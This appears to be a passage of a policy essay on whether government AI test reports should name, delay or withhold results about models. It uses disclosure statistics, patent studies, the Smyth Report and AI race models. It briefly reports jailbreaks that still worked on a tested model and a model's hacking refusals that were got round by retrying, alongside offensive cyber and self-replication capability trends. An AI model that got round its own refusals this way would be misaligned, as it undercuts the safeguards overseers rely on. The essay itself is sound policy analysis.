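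For example, UK AISI reported that in 2025 it tested the first model able to complete any expert-level hacking task. Its later post on Mythos Preview added that no model could do this before April 2025. A reader would probably suspect o3 or o4-mini, which OpenAI released in the middle of that month. But Google and Meta had also released models in the previous few weeks, and the date may be when the model was tested, not when it was released.

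UK AISI also tested later versions of some models released before 2025 and plotted them at the original release date. A reader who matched one of those points to a model might attribute the later version's score to the original.

Another chart plots models' scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, against how often attacks on them succeeded. Developers routinely publish their models' GPQA scores, so a reader could look for a model's published score on one axis and read its resistance to attack off the other. Statisticians call a detail like this a quasi-identifier, which is information other than a name that can identify someone when combined with outside data. A GPQA score is a poor identifier if several models have similar scores, or if UK AISI's scores differ from the developers' own.

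A report's text can also narrow down who developed an unnamed model. UK AISI compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first system's protections against biological misuse, and over seven hours to get past those of the second, "Model B". UK AISI attributed such progress to new measures at several companies, and gave examples from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Model B came from one of these two, the other could work out whose it was, because it would know the model was not its own. But "several companies" could also include other developers.

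### What a statistical agency would withhold

Statistical agencies have the same problem when they publish, for example, the total sales of an industry with only a few firms. Many agencies require each figure to cover a minimum number of firms, often three. If a figure covers only two, each firm can subtract its own sales from the total and learn the other's.

The dominance rule covers industries in which a few large firms account for most of the total. A figure is unsafe to publish if the n largest firms contribute more than k percent of it. With n = 2 and k = 85, for example, the agency would withhold a total if the two largest firms supplied more than 85% of it.

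The p-percent rule asks how closely one firm could estimate another's figure. Suppose N firms contribute amounts x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ x_N to a total T. The second-largest firm knows x₂, so it can estimate the largest firm's amount as T − x₂. That estimate is too high by the combined amount of all the other firms:

(T − x₂) − x₁ = x₃ + x₄ + … + x_N

The total is unsafe if this error is less than p percent of the largest amount:

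x₃ + x₄ + … + x_N < (p / 100) · x₁

Under the p-percent rule, a published total fails if one contributor can use it to estimate another's figure to within p percent. Agencies choose p themselves and often keep it secret. With only two contributors, each can subtract its own figure from the total and get the other's exactly, so the total fails for any p above zero.

The Kimi K3 report gives the most cyber-capable American models an average of 28.5 steps on the 32-step range The Last Ones, but it does not give the number of models averaged. If, hypothetically, there were two models from different developers, and one developer knew that its own had scored 30, it could work out that the other had scored 27, because the two scores must add up to 2 × 28.5 = 57.

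The assumption that a developer knows its own score is realistic, since UK AISI shared findings with developers in 2024 and gave Anthropic its conclusions about Mythos 5 in 2026. But the developer would also have to know how many models are in the average. The table extends the example to larger groups.

| Models in the average | Average of the other models | Possible score of any one of them |
|---|---|---|
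| 2 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | 27.75 | 23.5 to 32 |
| 4 | 28 | 20 to 32 |
| 5 | 28.1 | 16.5 to 32 |

The ranges are limited because no model can take more than 32 steps. With three models, the other two scores add up to 55.5. Since neither can be above 32, both must be at least 23.5. The p-percent rule doesn't account for this maximum. If the three scores were 30, 28.5 and 27, the error in the formula would be 27, or 90% of the largest score, and the figure would easily pass. Agencies designed the rule for amounts such as sales, which have no fixed maximum. When models score near the top of a scale, their average reveals more than the rule suggests.

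The same limit helps readers who have no score of their own. If two models average 28.5, neither can have scored below 25.

### The former antitrust safety zone

US antitrust agencies once had a similar standard for companies that exchange data. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission set it out in health care guidelines in the 1990s, and lawyers in other industries used it as a rule of thumb. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and recipients could not identify any provider's figures. Each published statistic also had to draw on at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of it.

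The Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in February 2023, calling them outdated and too permissive about information sharing. The Federal Trade Commission followed in July. The safety zone never covered government reports on AI models, but it shows roughly how much pooling regulators once considered safe.

How much an average hides depends more on the number of companies than on the number of models. If three of the five models in an average come from one developer, that developer has 60% of the weight. The Trends Report covers more than 30 systems, but developers release several models a year, so those systems may come from far fewer companies.

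Five American companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, have agreed to supply models for testing with reduced safeguards. A government could technically meet the standard by averaging one model from each, which would give every company a weight of 20%. But the average would no longer measure the distance to the strongest models. If, again hypothetically, the two leaders scored 30 and 27 steps and the other three scored 16 each, the average would be 21. Kimi K3, at 17, would then appear to be four steps behind, instead of 11.5 steps behind the average of the two leaders.

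The age requirement would also be hard to meet. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment a week after K3's release and compared the model with the latest American ones, which made it useful to governments deciding how to respond. Results for American models that were all over three months old would not have shown how K3 compared with the latest ones. With so few leading companies, an average could pass either test by including weaker companies or, for the safety zone, by waiting, but it would then be a poor source on the current frontier.

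### Putting names back on the Kimi K3 figures

The Kimi K3 report also contains some results for individual unnamed models. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that four publicly released closed-weight models solved The Last Ones, and that the most capable did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

Earlier posts by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provide one possible name. In May, AISI reported six completions for the newer version of Mythos Preview and three for GPT-5.5. However, Mythos Preview does not fit well because Anthropic had never released it publicly.

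Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reprints UK AISI's conclusions, including six completions in ten attempts for Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, to the public. UK AISI also compared Mythos 5 with "any other publicly available model", so it seems to have counted Mythos 5 as public. The result of six completions therefore probably belongs to Mythos 5. UK AISI's earlier posts on the range do not report seven completions for any model, so the model behind that result remains unidentified.

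A rival could also combine the completion counts with the average. Suppose the 28.5-step average covers only the two models that completed the range six and seven times, with ten attempts each. Together they took 20 × 28.5 = 570 steps. The 13 completed attempts took 13 × 32 = 416 steps, leaving 154 for the seven failed attempts, or 22 each. The rival could then guess that these models tend to get stuck about two-thirds of the way through, which neither published figure shows by itself. If the average covers other models, the calculation is wrong.

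ExploitBench gives a firmer result. From the July charts for Kimi K3, The Decoder read an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, released six days earlier, the best score was 57%, for Mythos Preview. At least one model in the July average must therefore have scored 76.2% or more. Unless CAISI had changed its set-up drastically, that model was not in the earlier report.

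Mythos 5 is an obvious candidate, because Anthropic had reported a score of 78% for it in June. But Anthropic's scores may not be comparable with CAISI's. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview at 69%, 12 points above CAISI's figure, and counted the milestones a model reached over three attempts. It also warned that its results might not match public rankings.

Averaging offers little protection when others run the same test. *ExploitBench* (2026), the paper by Lee and Brumley that introduced the test, covers nine models, including Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card also lists the test among the company's cyber evaluations. An institute that leaves out names cannot stop developers and academics from publishing named scores on the same tasks. Outsiders cannot easily run The Last Ones, and its seven completions remained unmatched to named models.

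All these steps use public documents, but no rival or foreign government has disclosed taking them.

### What pooling does hide

The details of a model's failures are much harder to recover. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each completed The Last Ones six times, but UK AISI's conclusions in Anthropic's document show that they differed on Cooling Tower, the industrial range. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5 never did, and it reached only two of the seven milestones involving industrial equipment. Their average of 1.5 completions would describe neither model and would hide Mythos 5's worse result.

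UK AISI also tested models on a newer range, "Doing Life", which has some basic defenses. No model had completed all 23 steps by June. Mythos 5 reached step 21 more consistently than any other model, but Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. A single pooled score would omit these details, which a competitor could use to decide which weakness to target.

Averages also hide whether models fail at the same tasks. The leading American models reached the last stage of an attack on an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. If there were two such models, the number of flaws that at least one of them could fully exploit would be anywhere from 20, if they succeeded on the same tasks, to 40, if they succeeded on entirely different ones. The per-task table in the 2024 report on o1 let readers check for this kind of overlap on Cybench.

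Averages can also hide prices. In its July post on open-weight models, UK AISI estimated that one full-length run on a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average, about $24, would mislead anyone trying to work out what an attack costs. UK AISI also noted that V4 Pro occasionally refused short hacking tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and that a few repeat attempts got round this. A pooled success rate would hide both the refusals and how easy they were to get round.

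Pooling results hides less from foreign governments than from competing companies. A government that wants to know how far Chinese models are behind American ones can compare K3's 17 steps with the American average of 28.5. It doesn't need to know whether Anthropic or OpenAI is in the lead, but a company deciding which rival to worry about does.

### What it costs buyers and researchers

Governments can use test results for planning without knowing whose models produced them. The Trends Report, for example, shows that the best models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to about 50% two years later. On UK AISI's tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best score rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Companies may also object less to findings that don't name them, although there is no direct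 evidence of this.

Buyers lose more when a report leaves models unnamed. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took experts many hours to break. The UK government acknowledged in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that protection "still varies across companies". A bank or hospital choosing a supplier would want to know which companies had the weak protections, but the report does not name them. A developer with poor safeguards also faces less pressure from its customers to improve them.

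Anonymous results are hard to check because researchers cannot rerun a test on the same model, compare the score with the developer's own, or investigate whether an unusual result came from the model or the set-up. The confusion over the two versions of Mythos Preview shows how exact the labels need to be. Epoch AI could trace the confusion because the testers had named the model and UK AISI had disclosed that it later received a newer version. If the results had been two unlabeled points on a chart, outsiders might have seen only a contradiction.

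UK AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report. By late October 2026, its blog listed no second edition, but AISI had published several more evaluations that named the models.

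## How much do delay and withholding protect?

An institute that names a model can still limit what rivals learn by delaying publication or withholding some results. So far the delays have been short.

| Model | Released or announced | Report published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days |
| OpenAI's o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
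| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | By 14 April 2026 | 7 days at most |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 14 days |

The newest models in the Trends Report of 18 December 2025 dated from October, so they were at least 48 days old.

The institutes may have needed these intervals to finish their work, rather than choosing them to protect anyone. For o1, US AISI and UK AISI ran the full set of tests, fixed bugs, ran everything again and then wrote up the results.

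### What each kind of delay protects

A delay between testing and publication gives the developer time to fix a weakness before competitors read about it. Anthropic and OpenAI both had this chance, because they received the institutes' findings before release. Waiting until release also keeps an unannounced product secret. However, the results may describe a model that has since changed, as the early version of o1 probably had. Outsiders can rarely calculate the delay, because the 2024 reports mention only a "limited period" of access. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was a month at most, since CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and published on 1 May.

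If the delay is counted from a model's public release, rivals can test the model themselves in the meantime, so each week of delay leaves less for them to learn from the report. Results on private tests are the exception, because rivals still can't run those tests after a month.

Delaying a report on a restricted model protects little unless the delay lasts until general availability. UK AISI published its report on Mythos Preview a few days after the model was announced, but most companies had no access to the model, so the wait hardly reduced what the report added to what rivals could learn themselves. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, about two months later. If UK AISI had waited until then, rivals could have tested a similar model themselves, though only with the safeguards on.

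Kimi K3 was only partly released when UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment. Customers could already use it through Moonshot AI's service, but nobody outside the company could download it for another four days.

### How quickly the information ages

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much a delay matters. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every D months. If that length is H₀ when a model comes out, then t months later it is

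H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D)

A report published after a delay of t months therefore describes a frontier that has since moved on by a factor of 2^(t/D).

The Trends Report gave a doubling time of eight months for hacking tasks. UK AISI called this an upper bound, so progress might be faster. In February 2026, the institute estimated 4.7 months. Lyptus Research, a private AI safety firm, tested models against ten security professionals and estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table shows how far the frontier moves under each estimate.

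| Delay | D = 8 months | D = 5.7 months | D = 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| 3 months | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| 6 months | 1.68 | 2.07 | 2.42 |
| 12 months | 2.83 | 4.30 | 5.87 |

If the best models can complete one-hour tasks when the model covered by a report is released, a month later they can complete tasks of 65 to 70 minutes, and a year later tasks of just under three hours to almost six. Over the one-week wait for Kimi K3, task length grows by 2–3%, which is far too small to matter. Even a three-month delay, as in the old antitrust safety zone, would leave a competitor with a fairly good picture of the frontier.

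The figures for long delays are much less certain. The AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, but leaving out any single model moved that estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over a year, that range gives growth by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin, and the institute could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

Progress also comes in jumps when companies release new models, so a result can stay current for weeks and then suddenly become outdated. In mid-April 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model known to have completed The Last Ones. By 23 July, Kimi K3 and four publicly available closed-weight models had also completed it. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that such solves were "no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

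The formula describes the frontier, which not every reader cares about. A company that competes with a particular product wants that product's scores for as long as customers keep buying it. A developer four to seven months behind can use a leading model's results as a target until it catches up, so a one-month delay would still leave it three to six months to use them.

### Weaknesses and test methods

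Specific weaknesses may last much longer than a general level of ability. When US AISI and UK AISI tested the safeguards on Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet, some jailbreaks that were already public still worked, even though Anthropic could have read about them beforehand. But known attacks do not always work on a new model. GLM-5.2, for example, resisted known hijacking attacks.

How long an institute should withhold details of a weakness depends on how long the developer needs to fix it, which cannot be worked out from the doubling time. Waiting helps less for open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

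A held-out test can also stay useful for a long time if its tasks remain private, but it becomes less useful as models improve. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that UK AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult "for a lot longer". The range no longer separates the strongest models by success rate, so the institute would now lose less by publishing its details.

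### What earlier publication did to patents

Economists have studied whether the timing of patent publication changes what rivals do, but there is no comparable evidence for AI test reports. The US patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which in 2000 took about three and a half years on average. Under a 1999 law, it publishes most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, arguing that it would harm inventors.

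Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 US patent applications, each with a European "twin" for the same invention. Since 1977, the European Patent Office had published applications after 18 months, so the law changed the timing only for the American twin. Comparing the twins separates the effect of earlier publication from differences between inventions.

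After the change, later patents cited the American ones 14.7% more often over ten years, and the citations arrived 25–29% sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors were avoiding work others had already done. Companies whose patents came out about 16 months earlier because of the law raised their research spending by 4%.

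Competitors did use the information sooner, as a company worried about disclosure would expect, but the companies most exposed to the change spent more on research. Valentine (2019) wrote in *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?* that a company loses some of its lead when it has to disclose, but gains from what its competitors disclose. Earlier publication also helped inventors find partners. In the biomedical industry, it cut the delay before licensing deals by about 10 months, according to *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*.

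In the study, the European twin was already public after 18 months, so a determined American competitor could have read about the invention there. Publication in the United States still increased citations, without an offsetting fall in citations to the European twins. This suggests that rivals don't always find information that is available to them. When anyone can buy or download a model, a government report on its public benchmark results may therefore still spread information that was, in principle, available to everyone.

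Patents are an imperfect comparison for test reports. A patent must explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, while a test report gives scores. Patent applicants also get some legal protection in return, including a possible claim to royalties for use between publication and grant. The law also moved publication by about two years, or 1.5 years in the final version of the study by Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023). At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the AI frontier advances by a factor of 14 in 18 months. The patent evidence makes it plausible that timing affects competitors, but it cannot show whether two more weeks would have made any difference to o1's competitors.

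### Leaving results out

UK AISI published no biology findings on Sonnet or, a month later, on o1. It normally kept its results private at the time. AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mostly shared results within government and with AI companies.

The Trends Report later supplied part of the missing information without naming models. It reported that models first beat PhD-level biologists on UK AISI's private, open-ended biology questions in early 2024. Anyone who relied on the Sonnet report had seen only US AISI's multiple-choice results, in which the model usually did worse than experts. Both findings may be correct, since the tests were different, but the US results made AI look weaker at biology than the UK results did.

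UK AISI also publishes findings while withholding the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It reported that people without scientific training had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus if they used a leading model than if they used only the internet. Readers learn how much the models help without learning how to get that help.

This kind of withholding protects the public more than it protects the developer, because companies don't compete to sell dangerous biology, and a competitor could buy access to Sonnet and hire biologists to question it.

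### What a gap reveals

Readers notice when something is missing. MLex pointed out on the day of the Sonnet report that only the American biology results had appeared. A suspicious reader might conclude that the British results were alarming. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the institute withholds results that are not alarming:

odds after seeing the gap = odds before × P(withheld | alarming) / P(withheld | not alarming)

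Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's biology results are alarming. If the institute withholds every alarming result and one in five of the others, seeing that the results are missing should raise the reader's estimate to about 36%. If it withholds all biology results, the estimate should stay at 10%.

Readers could not tell from the Sonnet report alone which policy UK AISI followed. A general policy became the more likely explanation when NIST published the o1 results with the same gap and the same wording. An institute that wants a gap to reveal nothing therefore has to leave out the same subjects every time, even when the results are reassuring. For the same reason, the general US halt reveals little about any one American model.

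Explaining why tests are missing can also help. UK AISI and CAISI attributed the missing Kimi K3 tests to Moonshot's hosting, which gave readers less cause to suspect that the results were sensitive.

### What delay costs defenders

Open-weight models trail closed-weight models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, so defenders have about that long to prepare after a closed-weight model comes out. Each month that a report is delayed leaves them one month less. A one-month delay uses up between a seventh and a quarter of their time, and if the gap is four months, a three-month delay leaves them only one month.

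The frontier advances by only 9–16% during the same one-month delay. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that a short delay hides little from rivals and uses up a noticeable share of the time defenders have. A delay of six months or more, long enough for the general picture to go out of date, could use up all of defenders' time.

Governments can reduce this cost by warning some defenders privately, but those warnings are less likely to reach a small company or a local hospital. The cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

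Publishing lets officials point to a specific result. On 1 December, the day the Zero Energy report came out, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organizations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wanted them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. By then, GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved the range, had been on sale with its safeguards on for about 12 weeks. UK AISI may not have been able to report sooner, since it had to build the range first.

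Withholding the details of a test harms most defenders much less than delaying the result does. A hospital's IT staff need to know that a model can take over a network better protected than their own without human help, and which basic precautions to take. They can act on that without knowing the model's route, although a skilled security team might have used it to check its own network.

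## What do rivals do with such knowledge?

A published score affects competition only if a reader acts differently because of it. A rival could use it to set a target, decide where to put staff and computing power, choose a model to imitate, or time a release. Companies make these decisions in private, so outsiders mostly see what they announce afterwards.

### From a score to a decision

Rivals most visibly use such knowledge to set targets. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it compared the model's hacking scores with those of named American models, so at least one Chinese developer measures its progress against them. But Z.ai did not need a government report to set that target, because developers publish many such scores themselves.

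DeepSeek cannot train on PortBench, which is a held-out test, but it knows from CAISI how far V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 on it. It could write its own program-porting tasks and train on those instead, though nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it has.

Companies rarely explain how they divide staff and computing power between projects, so there is very little evidence of how scores affect those decisions. The effect is also hard to predict. Moonshot AI learned in July that Kimi K3 could not finish any exploit on ExploitBench. Its managers might have assigned more people to hacking skills, or they might have been relieved, since a model that is better at attacks gives Washington more reason to restrict it.

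A developer could also use a strong result to choose which model's answers to copy. A White House adviser alleged that Moonshot distilled Fable, but even if it did, it could have picked the model for its general reputation. Government hacking scores would be a poor guide to that choice, because a distiller with ordinary access gets the version with its safeguards on.

On timing, neither Moonshot's release of K3's weights nor Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3's gives any sign that a report made a difference.

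Most documented uses of these reports, such as those by Anthropic and Z.ai staff, are in public arguments. This may not be the main use, because outsiders can't see what rivals do with the reports privately.

### Proof that something can be done

When UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, anyone who had thought AI couldn't carry out such long attacks had good reason to change their mind, even without knowing how Anthropic had done it.

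In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom noted that showing something is possible can, by itself, make others more likely to succeed at it. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards facts that are already public, which saves them from having to search through many alternatives.

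The report on Mythos Preview posed little data hazard, since UK AISI disclosed neither how the model was trained nor a usable attack. The idea was already public because Anthropic had announced the model, though a government test made it harder to dismiss. Later reports may have done more to draw attention to hacking, because an institute that publishes one cyber evaluation after another gives the impression that the important advances are there.

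Bostrom also separated hazards by who benefits. An enemy hazard strengthens someone who may want to harm us, while a competitiveness hazard strengthens a competitor who may intend no harm. The same score can be either, depending on whether a foreign military or a rival company reads it.

Bostrom uses the atomic bomb as his example of a proof of possibility. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, the historian Michael Gordin explained that American scientists did not know until about 1943 whether a bomb could be built. After Hiroshima, Soviet scientists knew that it could.

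On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, had the text vetted. According to Gordin, the standard was that it should contain only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one to two years. This is an early version of the test of added information, and a generous one, since one to two years was a large part of the four that passed before the first Soviet bomb exploded.

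Soviet engineers learned from public sources how many plants they would need, the basic order of processes, and what factory workers had to know. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) quotes, from Gordin's book, the physicist Leo Szilard's view that the Smyth Report "clearly indicates the road" other nations would have to travel. A state railway publisher brought out a Russian edition of the report in Moscow in 1946, according to the catalog LinguaHiroshima.

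Soviet spies had also gathered about 1,000 pages of relevant material. The most important fact in it was that a plutonium bomb could not use the simple "gun" design, in which one piece of material is fired into another. But Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, feared disinformation and had everything checked repeatedly. Only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read it. Many Soviet physicists did not learn how much the spies had supplied until the late 1980s. The Smyth Report, by contrast, could go to anyone who needed it. Gordin thinks the Soviet Union would probably have built the bomb almost as quickly without espionage.

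Soviet readers also noticed what the Americans removed from the Smyth Report after its first printing. That printing mentioned that by-products of fission had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford from working. The Princeton edition, published a month later, left that sentence out. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition but included the sentence. The American physicist Arnold Kramish, who compared the texts in 1948, concluded that someone had studied them in great detail.

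A government report on an AI model gives a rival much less help than the Smyth Report, which described which industrial processes had worked. UK AISI described what a finished model could do. This is closer to the news of Hiroshima, which showed that an atomic bomb could be built. A few details do suggest a method, however. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's token limit, so a rival could infer that longer attempts were worth paying for and test this cheaply on its own model.

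Knowing that an atomic bomb was possible was also not enough for the Soviet Union to build one. It had to construct a huge industrial complex, and the supply of uranium limited its progress. A laboratory short of computing power would probably face a similar obstacle, even if it had read many government reports.

Bostrom also raised the possibility that a country's secrets leak faster the further ahead it is, and that it may be unable to hide more than about one generation of technology. In that case, rushing ahead would help its followers advance too, without lengthening its lead. By the same reasoning, a report on a model far ahead of the field may teach followers more than a report on one slightly ahead. But Bostrom was cataloging ways information can do harm, and did not try to estimate how often they occur.

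### What a rival's failure teaches

Test reports also show what models cannot do. The best evidence on how companies respond to a competitor's failure comes from the drug industry. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, begins with a simple rule for deciding whether to continue a project:

p · V − c > R

Here p is the probability of success, V is the payoff from success, c is the cost, and R is what the company could gain by doing something else. If V is 100, c is 40 and R is 10, the company should continue only if it thinks the chance of success is above 50%.

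News about a rival changes both p and V, usually in opposite directions. Suppose a laboratory puts its chance of success at 30% and then learns that a competitor has succeeded at the same thing. It might raise its estimate to 60%, which alone would make the project worth starting. But if the competitor has also taken part of the market and V falls to 70, the project is worth only 2 after costs, and the laboratory should still do something else. A rival's failure suggests a lower chance of success but a less crowded market.

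To find out which effect is stronger, Krieger collected data on all clinical drug projects from 1997 to 2014 and focused on phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger compared how often companies dropped projects after a competitor's failure with how often they did so otherwise, allowing for the normal life cycle of a project.

On average, a competitor's failure of any kind made almost no difference to whether a company dropped its own project. The effect depended on whether the two projects used the same technology. If they did, the company became 23% more likely to drop its own. The rate more than doubled if the projects also aimed at the same disease, and rose by 18% if they aimed at different diseases. When a competitor failed with a different technology in the same market, companies did not react on average, although they became less likely to quit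 if there were few other competitors. Companies responded less to all such news when their own projects were in the final stage of trials.

Krieger estimates that if companies had not learned from each other's published results, they would have run phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters, or 3.7% more, and that this learning redirected over $2 billion of research spending. Competitors therefore act on such results, which can save money they would otherwise spend repeating a failure.

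AI companies can learn less from each other's failures than drug companies can. A drug company usually knows how a competitor's drug is meant to work, but AI companies often cannot tell whether they share a technology. After K3 failed on exploits, for example, other developers could not tell whether Moonshot had used a method they also relied on or had put little work into the model's hacking ability.

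AI failures also go out of date quickly, whereas failure in a human trial is usually much more final. Mythos Preview failed on UK AISI's industrial range in April, but a newer version completed it in May. A competitor that gave up on this kind of attack because of the April result would have made a mistake.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Companies have their own view of which information would help a rival, and one recent case made part of that view public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR is a non-profit, not a government body, and Anthropic gave it far more access than the testing institutes are known to have had. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), this access included data on the main stages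 of training, the computing power used in each area, scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff.

In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It let METR publish its main conclusions but removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

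Competitors could learn a good deal from the conclusions alone. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz adds that the public version includes results for internal models. Those results made it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed, as a reader could have done from the released models alone.

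In Bostrom's terms, Anthropic withheld the data but let the idea become public. A rival that had doubted that AI could greatly speed up AI research now had an outside estimate that it could, but no details of how Anthropic had done it.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the full text, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called the removed material "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a company with reasons not to publish material can still show it to a committee in confidence, and that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of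 public safety.

Anthropic let METR publish results but removed much of the evidence that explained them. In June it had reprinted UK AISI's conclusions about Mythos 5 in its own system card. The company seems to regard the causes of progress as more sensitive than test results, which make up almost all of the content of government reports on named models. It may have other reasons to keep its internal data private, though, and outsiders cannot judge whether the redacted passages would have helped anyone.

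### When rivals know where they stand

A report may change how much risk a competitor is willing to take, even if it teaches that competitor nothing about building a better model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) studied this with a mathematical model of several teams racing to build a powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's level of safety affects the risk.

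A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0, it does not mind who wins. Skill usually decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by neglecting safety when μ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three states of knowledge. The simplest case to follow has two teams and e = 1.

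If the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/2, up to the maximum of 1. If a team at safety s reduces it by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is worth sε/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/2. With n teams and enmity e, the same reasoning gives s = μ/(ne), so more teams or more enmity makes everyone less careful.

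If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses c/2. Stronger teams can afford more safety, and weaker ones gamble.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the result depends on the leader's advantage, Δ. The trailing team gets nothing from the leader's victory, so it is willing to cut its safety to zero. The leader can stay in front only if its own safety is no higher than Δ, so in a close race it takes almost no precautions.

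The table gives the resulting probability of disaster for two values of μ.

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race between AI teams and concluded that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Teams that know nothing plan for an average race, while teams that discover they are nearly level drop their precautions. Discovering a large lead reduces the danger only up to a point, because a leader that is already completely safe cannot become safer.

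Enmity matters as much as information. If enmity (e) drops to 0.5 with μ = 1, teams that know nothing choose complete safety, and the risk falls from 50% to zero.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a more mixed conclusion. In the earlier model, the team with the best score always wins. In theirs, a lead raises the chance of winning by an amount that can vary, and they call a race more decisive when a small lead gives a big advantage. They found that more decisive races were usually more dangerous.

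Research has found that revealing teams' capabilities can either increase or reduce risk-taking. Teams that turn out to be close compete harder and take more risks. But a team that turns out to be far ahead can be more careful, and one that is far behind has less reason to take risks in a race it will probably lose. Whether publication makes a disaster more likely therefore depends on how close the race is and what the teams believed beforehand.

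### How well the models fit public test reports

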